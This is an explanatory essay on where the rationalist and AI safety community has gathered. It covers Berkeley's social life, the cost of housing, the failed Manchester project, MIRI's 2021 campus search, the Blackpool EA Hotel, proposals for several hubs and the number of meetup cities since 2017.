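*The Seeker's Game* (2023) draws on formal interviews with fewer than ten people and casual conversations with about 30, most of them involved in AI safety, during a visit to Berkeley in February 2023. It tells the stories of about ten of them under Shakespearean names. "Romeo", who had come for an AI safety programme, felt in his first week that he had finally come home. "Brutus", a young researcher, was competing with his friends for the same opportunities and minded when he wasn't invited to parties. After a chance conversation, an established professional invited "Valentine" to an after-hours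 office party. He had not known that such parties existed, and he met leading researchers there who helped him think about his own work.

"Adrian" liked to talk about consciousness and whether moral truths exist, and other guests at parties gave him odd looks until he stopped. He thought Bay Area rationalists welcomed only certain kinds of strange ideas. If he was right, their tolerance was more conditional than Constantin had believed six years earlier. The author chose some stories because they might be typical and others because they were surprising, and did not know how representative they were.

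The complaints continued after Lighthaven opened. LessWrong describes the venue as a place for events and programmes meant to improve humanity's long-term future, which makes it closer to Arnold's Mission than to his Village. In December 2025, *Do you love Berkeley, or do you just love Lighthaven conferences?* described a man, a composite of several real people, who moved to Berkeley after a wonderful conference there. About half the people he had met lived elsewhere. Others were in San Francisco or San Jose, or were busy when he was free. The post considered his a fairly good outcome. Some others who moved never became as involved as they had hoped and eventually left.

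One commenter who had moved from New York was thriving in Berkeley more than in any other city, but had heard of people who took years to find good company because they had not arrived through a "Professional Track". Arnold, commenting on the same post, called Berkeley unusually "professionalized" and thought its many competing events could make it harder to find a community.

In 2017 Mowshowitz worried that a warm community would distract people from important work. These recent accounts suggest almost the opposite problem, that by 2025 Berkeley was so organised around that work that people without the right job could struggle to make friends.

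Both pictures rely on a small number of observers. The main witnesses from 2017 to 2019 knew one another's writing and often worked together. Hoffman and Arnold both promoted REACH's fundraiser, and Arnold helped Spikes plan the centre, so their agreement that Berkeley neglected its members is weaker evidence than it would be from strangers. The later accounts are more independent, but they come from a few dozen people at most. A survey of everyone who moved in a given year, including those who later left, would be much more informative, but nobody seems to have done one.

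The accounts agree on some practical points. Arnold advised people in 2019 not to move for the sake of the Village alone. He thought Berkeley made the most sense for someone who already had a job in the Mission, knew whom they would live with, or was ready to put a lot of effort into building a community. He said anyone else could visit for a few months first to see whether they found a home.

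## The case for moving the community somewhere cheaper

Some critics didn't object to gathering in one city but thought Berkeley was the wrong one, mainly because housing was so expensive. In *The Rationalist Community's Location Problem*, the post that opened the 2020 debate, mingyuan wrote that people had been telling Berkeley's rationalists to live elsewhere since the first of them settled there. Between 2017 and 2021, one group founded a rival community in England, people proposed other cities in hundreds of comments, and MIRI came close to leaving California, but the community's centre stayed in Berkeley.

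### What housing cost

One commenter estimated that a room in a Berkeley group house cost about $1,000 a month in 2020. Another had lived in neighbouring North Oakland for six years, mostly in group houses or with a partner, and had paid more than that in only one of them. People who shared houses therefore avoided much of the Bay Area's notorious expense.

They could still have paid less elsewhere. Two AI safety researchers in Reno, Nevada, offered a room in their house for $400 a month, and a resident of Madison, Wisconsin, offered one for $450. Someone moving from Berkeley to the room in Reno would have saved $7,200 a year. Moving to Seattle would have saved less, since rents there were about 20% below Berkeley's.

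The gap was much wider for anyone who wanted a whole house. In 2017 a three-bedroom house in Berkeley cost around $1 million, according to *The Craft & The Community*. A buyer needed a $200,000 deposit and then paid about $48,000 a year on the loan. Day care for one child added $22,800, bringing the total to nearly $71,000 a year before taxes and repairs. In 2020 a Colorado resident put the median home price at $450,000 in Denver and $350,000 in Colorado Springs. Scott Alexander reported that a housing cost index for Phoenix was a fifth of Berkeley's. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from residents and property websites and cover different kinds of home.

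High prices were a serious problem for parents but only a modest one for a single programmer in a shared house. One commenter suspected that some rationalists said they did not want children because they could not see how to afford them. Another predicted a "rationalist baby boom" within five years if the centre moved somewhere cheaper and better for families. Nobody has tested either idea, but some people may well have left Berkeley, or never come, because they wanted a family.

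Prices also affected which jobs people could do. One commenter said that high living costs use up people's spare time and money, so fewer occupations are compatible with belonging to the community. The founder of the rival community in England made the same point with an imaginary engineer who leaves Ohio for a group house in Berkeley and takes a job at Facebook, 34 miles away. He works 50 hours a week and drives for 15. After chores, meals and email, he has 18 waking hours a week left, including time for the blog that first got him noticed in Berkeley. The example somewhat favors the founder's argument, since the engineer could have found a job nearer home. But he moved to work on the community's projects, and he ends up with less time for them than he had in Ohio.

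### Rent saved and pay lost

Moving to a cheaper city saves money only if the mover's income holds up. Berlin had several supporters in 2020. Rents there were about two-thirds lower than in New York, and residents reported getting by in English. But one commenter guessed that most of the software engineers in their circle would earn only 30% of their former pay. Suppose an engineer earned $150,000 in the Bay Area and rented a room in a group house:

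- pay lost: $150,000 × 70% = $105,000 a year
- rent saved, even if the room in Berlin were free: $12,000 a year

The lost pay is almost nine times the saving. Tax would have taken some of that pay, but German taxes are also higher. The commenter first guessed that people's spare income would fall by half, then raised the estimate to about 75% after allowing for taxes and for how cheaply most of the commenter's friends already lived. If pay fell by 70%, free rent would make up the loss only for someone who had been earning about $17,000 or less.

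The calculation is very different for people who don't work in software, perhaps half the community. Someone who earns $40,000 and cuts their yearly rent from $12,000 to $6,000 comes out ahead as long as their pay falls by less than 15%. Someone whose pay doesn't depend on where they live keeps the entire saving.

Three months after leaving the Bay Area for Las Vegas, an independent researcher was paying roughly half as much rent for an apartment 50% bigger. The move cost about $300. The researcher was living on savings and had expected to run short of money within a year, but no longer did, and could therefore try research that would take longer to produce results.

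Rent matters a lot to someone living on savings. A hypothetical person with $60,000 who spends $3,000 a month, including $2,000 on rent, would run out of money after 20 months. Halving the rent would cut spending to $2,000 a month, and the savings would last 30 months. A donor who funds independent research would benefit in the same way, because the same grant would support the work for 50% longer.

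Cheap cities suited people with savings, grants or remote jobs, while Berkeley suited programmers who needed a local employer. The researcher expected others to make the same choice now that so many technology workers could work from home. That is a good argument for individuals to leave but a weaker one for moving everyone, because the programmers' salaries paid for much of what the community did, including donations.

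### The Kernel Project in Manchester

The rival community started in Manchester, England, in 2017. Its listing, Kernel Project, names Bendini as the organiser and describes a LessWrong group that would practise getting results and build institutions to last for decades. Bendini also wrote its manifesto, *The Craft & The Community*, which appeared after the project's first members had moved to Manchester.

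Bendini thought it irrational to put a community that was not trying to maximise its income in one of the most expensive cities in North America. Manchester was cheap, its economy offered many kinds of job, and the council was approving plenty of new housing. Most of the key members held British passports, so they could work there whatever happened after Britain left the European Union. Bendini avoided capital cities because too many of their residents come for a career and then leave.

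Bendini reported spending slightly less than £500 a month, or about $660, on everything except business. That is about $7,920 a year, a third less than the rent alone for a room in a Berkeley group house. Few people would manage on so little, but the plan was for members to live on part-time work or a small income from readers, and to spend the rest of the week on projects that would never make a profit.

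A Bay Area reader objected that lead programming jobs in Manchester were advertised at £30,000 to £50,000, while similar jobs in San Francisco paid at least $150,000 and sometimes $300,000 with shares. By the reader's reckoning, a house cost three or four years' salary in either place. Bendini replied by subtracting tax and rent from a high salary in each city:

- San Francisco: $167,000 a year left from $300,000, so about 6 years to buy a $1 million house
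- Manchester: £39,000 a year left from £60,000, so about 3.2 years to buy a £125,000 house

Both calculations assume that the buyer spends nothing on food or anything else. Bendini also chose a Manchester salary above the range the reader had quoted. The better reply was that most rationalists earned far less than $300,000. Bendini put the median for non-students at $75,000, and the project was meant for people who cared more about free time than pay.

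The project broke down over a shared house. Only one resident was named on the lease and the bills. That resident later wrote on LessWrong that the others had moved out without warning, owing about £3,000 between them, and that the Manchester community was now doomed. One of the others replied that the amounts were in dispute, that the leaseholder's negligence had caused damage, and that the leaseholder might owe them thousands once everything was counted. This housemate also accused the leaseholder of opposing the project for the nine months they had lived together. The leaseholder denied this and cited their offer of a second house for the project, though the housemates had also quarrelled over how to decorate it.

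Outsiders can't tell who was right, but the arrangement was fragile because one person carried the legal risk for everybody. Poverty made it more fragile, since a debt of £3,000, a few weeks' pay for a well-paid programmer, was six months of living costs on Bendini's budget. In the manifesto, Bendini had already criticised people who walked out of Bay Area group houses and left the others to find the rent, and had promised to take anyone who did so in Manchester to court.

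Manchester probably had problems besides unpaid rent. In a 2021 comment on *The Rationalist Community's Location Problem*, a former organiser of the city's meetups reported knowing of 30 to 50 rationalists, effective altruists and blog readers in and around Manchester. Nine came to that year's first Astral Codex Ten meetup, while London's drew about 150. As far as the organiser knew, nobody in Manchester had a paid job at a rationalist or effective altruist organisation. The organiser blamed a shortage of committed people and a lack of support from the wider community. Low rent made it easier to start something in Manchester but did not give other people a strong reason to come.

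### Dozens of cities and no agreement in 2020

By September 2020 the pandemic had scattered many of Berkeley's rationalists, and mingyuan thought there would never be a better time to move. She had earlier dismissed suggestions to move because hundreds of people had jobs, leases, schools and friends in Berkeley. Now she asked readers to make the case for a city, and listed the candidates she had already heard, including New York, Prague, Blackpool, a castle, a private island and "wherever the speaker is from".

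People tended to recommend their own area. A resident of Madison recommended Madison, a Finn recommended Oulu, and someone in Phoenix pointed readers to the case for Phoenix. They knew their cities well, and many gave figures for rent, crime and the number of restaurants. But few could say why someone with no connection to the city should choose it over another.

One commenter tried to choose a place by elimination, starting with the hub airports of three large American airlines. The commenter ruled out most of the West Coast because of wildfires and the South because of hurricanes, then looked for a good university town near one of the remaining airports. The top choice was Ann Arbor, Michigan, half an hour from Detroit's airport. The answer depends on the filters, since someone who minded snow more than wildfire smoke would have ruled out Michigan.

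Nearly every proposal met an objection that somebody considered decisive. Germany bans homeschooling, which many in the community planned to do. Sex between men was illegal in Singapore. Someone who had lived in Las Vegas for four years warned that it was too hot to go outside for three or four months of the year. They had also once announced a LessWrong meetup there, and nobody came. Another reader was collecting names for a settlement in Niobrara County, Wyoming, where 2,200 acres cost $1 million, and had promised $100,000 if enough people were interested. Someone replied that the nearest city where they could pursue their hobbies would be almost four hours' drive away.

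Staying close to Berkeley did not help much either. Habryka and some friends drove out to Moraga, a quiet suburb over the hills. The houses were small and about five times as far apart as in Berkeley, and there were no pavements or places for people to run into one another. Alexander thought Moraga was as expensive as Berkeley and bad for anyone without a car. The South Bay was more promising because it was cleaner and a little cheaper, but it had worse public transport.

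One commenter thought that a group could not find good weather, cheap property and a great city in one place, because other buyers want those things too and bid up the price. On this view, a group has to pick the few things it cares about most and give up the others. Another commenter answered that the Bay Area's housing market was so distorted that some other place might be better on every count. That could be true for one person, but it is much less likely for several hundred, because they disagree about what counts as better. Some would accept wildfire smoke to avoid winter, and others would accept winter to avoid the smoke.

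Alexander ruled out more places than anyone else. He rejected the rest of California because it had the same taxes, fires and power cuts, and thought Portland and Seattle were not enough cheaper than Berkeley to justify the move. He also argued that a new centre had to be in the United States, because most Americans would not emigrate and those who stayed would need a second centre anyway. That left New Hampshire and cities such as Phoenix, Salt Lake City, Colorado Springs and Austin.

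Mingyuan put the proposals into a public spreadsheet of almost 1,500 cells, and she was still asking for help to fill it in when she published *Location Discussion Takeaways* in November. By then she had concluded that people could not choose a place from the data until they agreed on what they valued. University towns and a few European cities drew the most serious interest, but no place came close to a majority, and she recommended staying.

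### MIRI's search for a campus

MIRI could move more easily than the community could, because it had one budget and a board that could decide. During the 2020 debate, one of its employees warned readers not to assume it would stay in the Bay Area. MIRI was considering Canada, probably near Toronto, and parts of the north-eastern United States. In May 2021 it announced on LessWrong, in *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion*, that it would move "with high probability" and hoped to choose a place within six weeks.

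MIRI wanted somewhere its researchers could think unusually clearly, and saving money was not the main purpose. It sought a campus of at least 20 acres, preferably more than 50, close to nature and quiet enough for long walks. It also wanted nearby restaurants, taxis and food delivery, low crime, affordable housing, a culture friendly to gay and transgender people, and a local government unlikely to turn against technologists. Very few properties for sale met all these conditions, and the searchers found none in Madison, which people had praised.

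After hundreds of hours they had cut long lists of candidates to 30 promising parts of the United States. They had found suitable properties near two towns:

| | Bellingham, Washington | Peekskill, New York |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 90,000 | 24,000 |
| Nearest big cities | Seattle, 80 to 120 minutes by car; Vancouver, 65 to 165 minutes | New York, 65 to 75 minutes by train |
| Main attractions | forest, restaurants, direct flights to Oakland | woodland trails, New York, buildings that needed less work |
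| Main worries | dark winters, few jobs | Lyme disease, higher state taxes |

Homes in Bellingham cost about 40% as much per square foot as homes in Berkeley, but MIRI was more excited about being near New York than near Seattle or Vancouver. Its staff could imagine a string of rationalist communities along the Hudson Valley railway, letting people live anywhere from a farmhouse to Manhattan. They also liked Austin, Reno, and the part of New Hampshire nearest Boston, though they had not found a campus in any of these areas. The announcement gave even odds between a campus near a town like Bellingham or Peekskill and ordinary offices in a city like Reno.

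One reader, who mentioned a connection to Open Philanthropy but was speaking personally, thought both towns were too far from a major city and that this would seriously limit whom MIRI could recruit. The reader added that people with working partners would be the most likely to refuse, because their partners might not find jobs in a small town. Another reader answered that staff could live in New York and take the train to Peekskill against the rush-hour traffic. That would have made it easier for partners to find work, but those staff would still have paid big-city rents.

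On 28 June, seven weeks after the announcement, board member Blake Borgeson, who had led the search, reported that MIRI would stay in the Bay Area unless it found a new reason to leave. It was staying mainly because it had become less sure of its research strategy at the end of 2020 and did not want to take on the large cost of moving based on a guess about what it would look like in two or five years. It also planned to rely less on its Berkeley office for the next year and expected some staff to live elsewhere.

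The argument is sound, and it applies to more than MIRI. If a move costs $1 million and saves $250,000 a year, it takes four years to pay for itself, so an organisation that may be very different in two years should probably wait. But this reasoning will nearly always favour staying, because few small research organisations know what they will need in four years.

Borgeson did not mention house prices, but he added that the two favourites had also come to look worse. Bellingham seemed too isolated, and its winter light too poor. The area around Peekskill had some of the highest rates of Lyme disease in the United States, and MIRI was still studying the danger when it stopped looking.

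### Why a community is hard to move

Arnold doubted that anyone could transplant 300 people, and mingyuan was concerned that a friendly, trusting small town might not stay that way if that many newcomers arrived together. But she thought the greater danger was that most people would not go at all.

While MIRI was considering a move to rural New Hampshire, she and her housemates went through all the rationalists they knew and could think of only five who might follow it there. This was an informal guess, made without asking the people on the list. But even if the true number was five times as high, about 375 of the Bay Area's 400 or so rationalists would have stayed behind.

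Mingyuan therefore wanted MIRI, if it moved, to choose a place where others could easily follow. It would need well-paid jobs, single people to date, an international airport within about two hours' drive, and no visa requirement for Americans. She noted that a village in Tasmania might have many attractions but would not have work for 200 extra people. These requirements make a move more likely to succeed but less worthwhile, because a large city with well-paid jobs and an airport is rarely very cheap.

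The number who would follow also depends on what each person expects the others to do. Someone who would hate to be one of five rationalists in New Hampshire might be glad to be one of 50. If there are 50 such people and each waits for the rest, none of them moves, although all of them would prefer to move together. MIRI had the same problem in 2021, when it asked readers how many of them might want to live near its favourite towns while the readers were waiting to hear where MIRI was going.

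Alexander suggested a remedy, borrowed from the Free State Project, a campaign to gather libertarians in one American state. Its supporters chose New Hampshire by a vote and signed a pledge to move there, which would take effect only when 20,000 people had signed. Economists call this an assurance contract. It removes the risk of going first, since nobody has to move until enough others have promised to come. For the rationalists he proposed three steps:

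1. Ask MIRI, CFAR and the Centre for Effective Altruism whether they would move, and if they refuse, decide whether to go without them.
2. Hold a vote on the location.
3. Open a pledge that binds everyone once a set number have signed, perhaps 50.

This is the most practical idea to come out of the debate, and a pledge would have measured support much better than a comment thread. It might have turned up far more than five people for New Hampshire. But it deals only with the fear of moving alone. People whose favourite city loses the vote can decline to sign, and some signers will change their minds when they have to give up a job or a lease. If 50 people sign and 60% keep their word, the 30 who arrive will find a smaller community than they were promised. A threshold of 84 would make up for this on average but would be harder to reach.

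The scheme also needed someone to run it, and nobody seems to have opened a pledge. Alexander found the project interesting but thought he was probably too attached to his own group house to take part. Many of the people with enough standing to persuade others to leave Berkeley were in the same position, because they had the most friends and the best jobs there.

One commenter from outside the Bay Area doubted that anyone could relocate a cultural centre on purpose and expected any change to be gradual. Someone replied that even gradual change would go better if everyone knew which city to choose, since nine people leaving Berkeley might otherwise end up with three each in Boston, Toronto and New Hampshire. Another commenter proposed starting with events to get people into the habit of visiting, then keeping lists of jobs and cheap rooms for those who wanted to stay.

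The most cautious advice was to attempt only moves that would make sense even if nobody else came, and that others could easily join later. The researcher in Las Vegas had made such a move, as had the two in Reno, who hoped to fill their house with AI safety researchers and then start a second one. Their spare room was 60% cheaper than one in Berkeley, and a bus to the Bay Area cost $20 and took about eight hours. The room was still empty in September 2021, about a year after they first offered it, though they admitted that they had not tried very hard to fill it.

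### After 2021

No later attempt to move the whole rationalist community is on record. The largest sudden migration in a related community was among effective altruists, many of whom were living in the Bahamas by early 2022 because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had its headquarters there. FTX's founder was then one of the movement's biggest donors. A March 2022 post on the effective altruists' forum cited this migration as evidence that many people would move if they had a good enough reason, but said the Bahamas would not make a good permanent base. FTX collapsed that November, removing the reason for effective altruists to be there.

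The episode suggests that people will follow money and jobs to a new place much more readily than they will agree on one by discussion. It also shows the risk of following a single donor. Berkeley's rationalists also depended heavily on a few donors, but they had many other employers nearby if the money ran out.

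## The case for several centres instead of one

Every plan to move the community required hundreds of people to agree on one city. A second hub needs only enough people to keep it going, and everyone else can stay in Berkeley. A commenter on *The Rationalist Community's Location Problem* made this point in 2020 and guessed that indecision was doing more long-term harm than splitting people between two hubs would. Another commenter suggested between three and five hubs, and someone replied that this would probably prove right.

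One LessWrong reader thought that the Bay Area stood out because so many organisations close to the community employed people there, and that people willing to run meetups elsewhere often wanted those jobs. If so, a city that offers only meetups will keep losing its organisers, and a second hub needs employers of its own.

### Recruiting in more places

Vaniver had observed that gathering people in one place helps the work, while spreading them out helps recruitment. Another LessWrong reader concluded that the right number of hubs depends on the goal. The reader thought one hub was best for supplying MIRI with staff, and for people who wanted most of their friends to be rationalists. But the reader thought many smaller hubs would be far better for spreading the ideas and finding new uses for them, because members would meet a wider range of people and problems.

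One organiser's history supports the case for several centres. The organiser had stayed on the edge of the community for years, partly because rationalist blogs were full of veiled references to personal quarrels in Berkeley. An announcement of Slate Star Codex meetups worldwide prompted the organiser to visit the nearest group, and its members were friendlier and more normal than expected. By 2020 the organiser was running a meetup.

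But another organiser, commenting on the location post, had held many meetups and could not remember converting anyone. The people who came were already rationalists. Local groups may therefore do more to turn readers into participants than to spread the ideas, which people can find online. An active group nearby might have helped one commenter, who spent the last two years of college wishing that the rationalists who had left for the Bay Area would return, but felt too shy to contact any of them.

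A 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that American effective altruism should centre on the East Coast because it had ten highly ranked universities to the Bay Area's two. The post would have left AI safety work in California. One critic answered that people who recruit students can live near the universities, and that graduates don't have to work where they studied. Another thought it was cheating to count Boston, New York and Washington as one hub, since people in a hub should be able to meet every week. These are good objections to a single East Coast centre, but they don't count against separate hubs in the three cities.

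Damian Tatum, who lived in New Orleans, wanted people to spread out much further and advised them to "go home". He thought someone might achieve more by campaigning for a better voting system in Charleston, West Virginia, than by joining a Bay Area start-up, because few people in Charleston were attempting anything similar. People with family in a small place might also find it easier to meet the mayor or the school board. Someone replied that this assumed others would listen to a lone rationalist, who would also be more likely to burn out without support. Several hubs would be a compromise, with more places to recruit and enough company in each.

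### People who won't move to Berkeley

A second hub would be most useful if it attracted people Berkeley couldn't. Some can't get an American visa, some can't afford the rent, and others dislike the local culture. Two commenters in the 2020 discussion therefore wanted the second hub to offer what Berkeley lacked. A copy of Berkeley would mostly divide the people who were already willing to live there.

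The effect of attracting new people may be large. A commenter on *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us* suspected that the benefits of a hub rise steeply as it grows and then level off, because nobody has time to know everyone. Suppose, with invented figures, that each person gets 2 units of benefit from a small local group, 8 from a hub of 250 and 9 from a hub of 400. Suppose also that 100 people would join a second hub but never move to Berkeley:

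- one hub of 400, with the other 100 in small groups: 400 × 9 + 100 × 2 = 3,800
- two hubs of 250: 500 × 8 = 4,000

Two hubs give a higher total benefit, although 400 people are slightly worse off. With only 50 newcomers and the same benefit of 8 per person, the single hub would have the higher total, 3,700 to 3,600. The case for a second hub therefore depends heavily on how many people are waiting for one, and nobody has counted them.

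Berlin offers some encouragement. A local organiser could think of only one person who had left its rationalist community for Berkeley, to work at OpenAI, but several who had moved to Berlin because of the community. The group kept meeting monthly in a park during the pandemic.

Several hubs would also allow more experiments in how to run a community, give more people a chance to lead, and make the movement less dependent on one city's habits. But some differences between cities may come from their size. One effective altruist liked Boston because its social pyramid was less obvious than the Bay Area's, where people noticed who had access to the best offices, but expected a pyramid to appear in Boston too if it became equally important.

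### Cities with different specialities

John Maxwell had suggested that rationalist groups specialise, but Mowshowitz wanted a speciality that wouldn't lose its people to Berkeley. Some cities have one because an institution there can't move. A person who wants to influence Congress, for example, has a lasting reason to live in Washington, even if many friends leave for California. The East Coast post assigned American policy to Washington and biosecurity, the prevention of dangerous epidemics, to Boston or Baltimore. It noted that animal welfare groups already had a sizeable presence in New York.

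*Where would we set up the next EA hubs*, a March 2022 forum post, recommended putting new hubs near governments or bodies such as the European Union, in places where the law makes it easy to start companies and hire foreigners.

If centres specialise, someone who switches from biosecurity to AI safety may have to leave Boston, and a couple who work on different problems may struggle to find one city for both careers. A large general hub avoids both difficulties. Specialisation also suits the professional side of the community much better than the social side, since it does little for people who mainly want rationalist friends.

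### Visits and temporary moves

Shortly after mingyuan recommended staying in the Bay Area, *How to get the benefits of moving without moving (babble)* proposed looking for ways to get what people wanted from a move without everyone leaving. One way is to move temporarily. A commenter in the 2020 discussion had recommended spending six months or a year in another hub, and wanted some people to go from the Bay Area to other places. Visitors would form friendships and learn how other groups worked, and groups outside California would gain experienced people for a while. The commenter also warned people who had made sacrifices to live in the Bay Area not to assume that everyone else lacked dedication.

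*"EA residencies" as an outreach activity* (Buck, 2019) described an earlier, shorter trip that several effective altruists had made to Slate Star Codex meetups on the East Coast. They wanted to find promising people and draw them further into effective altruism, and to talk one to one for a few hours with newcomers, for example in student groups.

Buck thought conversation was especially useful with people who had heard the movement's arguments and remained unconvinced. They often had a sound objection that the standard essays didn't address, and an essay that answered every objection would be far too long. The trip went mostly as Buck had expected, but he thought longer stays in each city might be more efficient than a tour.

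A visitor who stays with a local group for months can host events and teach others to host them. But a visitor who is looking for recruits may persuade the group's best organiser to leave, particularly if most of the suitable jobs are in California. Buck published the proposal in November 2019, and within four months the pandemic had stopped most travel. The proposal does not seem to have led to a regular exchange of staff between the Bay Area and other groups.

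CFAR held workshops in Prague in late 2017, which Europeans could attend without an American visa. By 2020, Prague was among the alternatives to Berkeley that people took most seriously. A Berkeley rationalist who was thinking of leaving asked about the Czech Republic and Poland, and someone recommended Prague because it already had a reasonable rationalist community. The workshops deserve only part of the credit for that community, because local effective altruists had done much of the organising.

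### The hotel in Blackpool

The cheapest attempt at another centre began in Blackpool, a seaside town in north-west England. Greg Colbourn bought the Athena Hotel there in 2018 and that June offered effective altruists free room and board for two years. People called it the EA Hotel. It advertised a four-day rationality workshop in June 2019 and became the Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research (CEEALAR) in January 2020.

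CEEALAR mainly supports people who show promise but are new to their field. Residents live and work together, and staff provide meals so that residents can study or start a project without worrying about money. Stays last up to 90 days, and residents can apply to extend them to a year. CEEALAR can cover the whole cost for grantees, and it charges paying guests at least £30 a night.

In an earlier appeal, CEEALAR put the cost of supporting one person at just under $1,000 a month when 20 places were full. It compared this with an average of $5,500 for an independent researcher on a grant. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the grant may go to a more experienced person and has to cover all their living costs. The hotel's costs have also risen. It planned a budget of about $355,000 for 2026, including new programmes:

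- 20 residents × 12 months = 240 months of accommodation
- $355,000 ÷ 240 = about $1,480 per resident per month

That is still little more than a quarter of the researcher's grant.

Despite its low costs, the hotel had only four months of money left in November 2023, according to CEEALAR's 2024 update, but it then raised enough to last through 2025. It also began to focus more on AI safety. In the winter of 2024–25 it tried to gather researchers, policy specialists and organisers in a building with room for 30. CEEALAR's *AI Winter Season at EA Hotel* described the aim as creating "a critical mass of concentrated activity".

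By late 2025 the hotel again had only about four months of money left, and its nineteenth-century roof was at risk of collapse. CEEALAR needed £30,000 for the roof alone and had yet to raise about 90% of its budget for 2026. Only 16% of its funding came from outside institutions, so a few grant-makers could decide whether it survived. Its new managers hoped to attract more support with a three-month AI safety fellowship and two hackathons. Some supporters worried that this would make it too much like other programmes, when its real advantage was giving people time to work on unusual ideas.

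The hotel hosted 66 grantees in 2025, 36% more than the year before. If about 20 people lived there at a time, the average stay was under four months. Its best success story involves ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps. The organisers of the British camp met at the hotel and ran the camp with the hotel's support. One of them later co-founded ML4Good as an organisation, which then received an 18-month grant to run 18 camps.

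Blackpool has therefore been a useful place to begin a career or a project, but it is far from a second Berkeley. Residents who want to stay in the field usually have to find an employer elsewhere.

### Are there enough people?

Jan Kulveit, an organiser from the Czech Republic, thought the movement neglected medium-sized hubs. He expected hub sizes in a healthy movement to roughly follow a power law, with one or two large hubs, several medium ones and many small ones. In the simplest version, the second-largest hub is half the size of the largest, and the third-largest is one third the size of the largest.

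Effective altruism seems to have enough people for several centres. In its 2020 survey, 100 respondents lived in the Bay Area, about 80 in London and about 50 in Oxford. The simplest power law would predict 50 in London and 33 in Oxford, so the movement was more evenly spread than the law predicts. A critic of Kulveit had already pointed out that earlier surveys, taken at face value, could justify more concentration. Kulveit suggested comparing the movement with young research fields and successful social movements instead.

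Rationalists are a smaller group, and New York's history is discouraging. The commenter who doubted that the community could sustain several hubs thought New York and the others had never got on well enough to form a happy worldwide community. The commenter added that hardly anyone wanted to be the rationalist equivalent of a pastor or bishop. Yudkowsky preferred to work on AI safety, and CFAR preferred to train people for work on existential risk. The plans for new hubs that seemed most likely to succeed came from parents who wanted a good neighbourhood for their children and were willing to take responsibility for its culture.

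The reply that Berkeley had taken New York's core members answers only part of this. Even if New York had enough people, it still needed some who wanted to organise and were content to stay. One LessWrong reader thought a lasting community outside the Bay Area needed either organisers who didn't want jobs at organisations close to the community, enough members to replace those who left, or such jobs in the same city.

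The alternatives to Berkeley that existed in 2020 mostly relied on other communities. One commenter listed Oxford, London, Prague and Blackpool, each of which had an organisation or group that drew people there. None of these hubs was mainly rationalist. Rationalists may have been too few to support a second hub alone, but they could join one that effective altruists or academics were already paying for.

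## Did groups outside Berkeley decline or recover?

Most of the losses that organisers complained about in 2017 and 2018 had happened in the few years before. Since then New York, Seattle, Boston and London have all had active groups, and Vancouver was holding meetups again in 2026. Of the cities most discussed, only Melbourne is missing from the spring 2026 list of gatherings. If recovery means that a reader can find a meetup, most groups recovered. It is much harder to tell whether they replaced the experienced people who left, because the best figures are counts of cities, in which a city with one beginner counts the same as one with ten experienced members.

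### How the meetup network works

Volunteers still run the local groups. LessWrong has a community page with a map of upcoming events, and many groups also keep a mailing list or chat server.

Scott Alexander gives these groups most of their publicity. In Slate Star Codex's *SSC Meetup* (2017), he asked for volunteers to host meetups in about seventy cities where a survey had found at least ten readers who wanted one. He told them the job was about as hard as choosing a coffee shop. He now publishes a worldwide list of meetups twice a year, called Meetups Everywhere. In Astral Codex Ten's *Fall Meetups Everywhere*, he wrote that many readers are vaguely interested but never go to a meetup until he makes a big deal of it. He hopes that the people who come will keep meeting for the rest of the year.

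A coordinator does most of the work behind the lists. Mingyuan held the post in 2019, and her successor, from the Boston group, was appointed in January 2023, according to *Skyler*, a page in an index to the blog. In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, the new coordinator said he keeps the spreadsheets, reimburses groups that need money and collects advice for new organisers. He also runs a survey, and *Post-ACX Everywhere Welcome!* (Crossman, 2024) asked people who had just attended Boston's spring meetup to fill in the same form sent to similar meetups around the world.

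### The number of cities since 2017

The first meetup list, Slate Star Codex's *SSC Meetups Everywhere* (2017), had 62 cities in 16 countries. Fourteen of the entries were existing LessWrong groups that had agreed to welcome the blog's readers. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Meetups 2018* (2018) listed 85 cities in 25 countries. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Meetups Everywhere Retrospective* (2019) gave both the number of meetups planned for 2019 and the number that organisers confirmed.

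The totals after the pandemic come from Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere 2021*, *Meetups Everywhere 2023*, *Spring Meetups Everywhere 2024*, *Meetups Everywhere 2024*, *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2025*, *Meetups Everywhere 2025* and *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026*. The figure for spring 2022 is less certain because it comes from the title of that round's post, "Spring Meetups In Seventy Cities", as it appears in *Riga*, another page of the index.

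| Round | Cities |
|---|---|
| Spring 2017 | 62 |
| Autumn 2018 | 85 |
| Autumn 2019 | 111 planned, 81 confirmed |
| Autumn 2021 | 170 |
| Spring 2022 | 70 |
| Autumn 2023 | 183 |
| Spring 2024 | over 80 |
| Autumn 2024 | 171 |
| Spring 2025 | over 180 |
| Autumn 2025 | over 180 |
| Spring 2026 | over 180 |

The network has roughly tripled since 2017, but the autumn rounds have hardly grown since 2021. The spring rounds were less than half the size of the autumn ones until 2025, when they became about as large.

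This is good evidence against a general collapse after 2017. It can't show how much groups had already declined by then, because the first round came after most of the departures that Mowshowitz and Gaensbauer described. A series starting in 2012 would be much more useful.

The lists also include meetups that may never happen. Volunteers planned 111 meetups in 2019, but nobody confirmed 30 of them. Among the confirmed ones, nobody attended Montreal's and only the organiser attended Medellín's, though a second reader contacted him a couple of weeks later. In 2026 the organiser in Baghdad warned that nobody had come to his earlier attempts, and the organiser in Oklahoma City planned to show up only if someone replied.

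Other features of the lists make the network look smaller than it is. Alexander advertises one meetup per city, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere Fall 2023* (2023), which was addressed to volunteers. The coordinator said in another comment on Astral Codex Ten that he often keeps only one meetup within 30 to 60 minutes' travel, so that everyone goes to the same big one. In August 2025 an active group in North Carolina was missing because of a clerical error, according to *[SPECIAL] Meetups Everywhere 2025* (2025), a message to its mailing list. One missing entry is therefore weak evidence that a group has stopped meeting.

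An entry also doesn't prove that a city has a regular group. When a reader asked how often to hold meetups, a commenter on Astral Codex Ten replied that once a month was probably a big stretch but twice a year was very doable. Some groups have dropped from monthly to twice-yearly meetups. Brisbane's used to meet monthly, but by the time of *Meetups Everywhere 2022* it met only when Alexander announced a round.

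### How many people come

The best available attendance figures are from autumn 2019, when 1,476 people went to the 81 confirmed meetups. Boston had 140, New York 120 and Berkeley 105, together about a quarter of the total. About 50 of the meetups had ten people or fewer.

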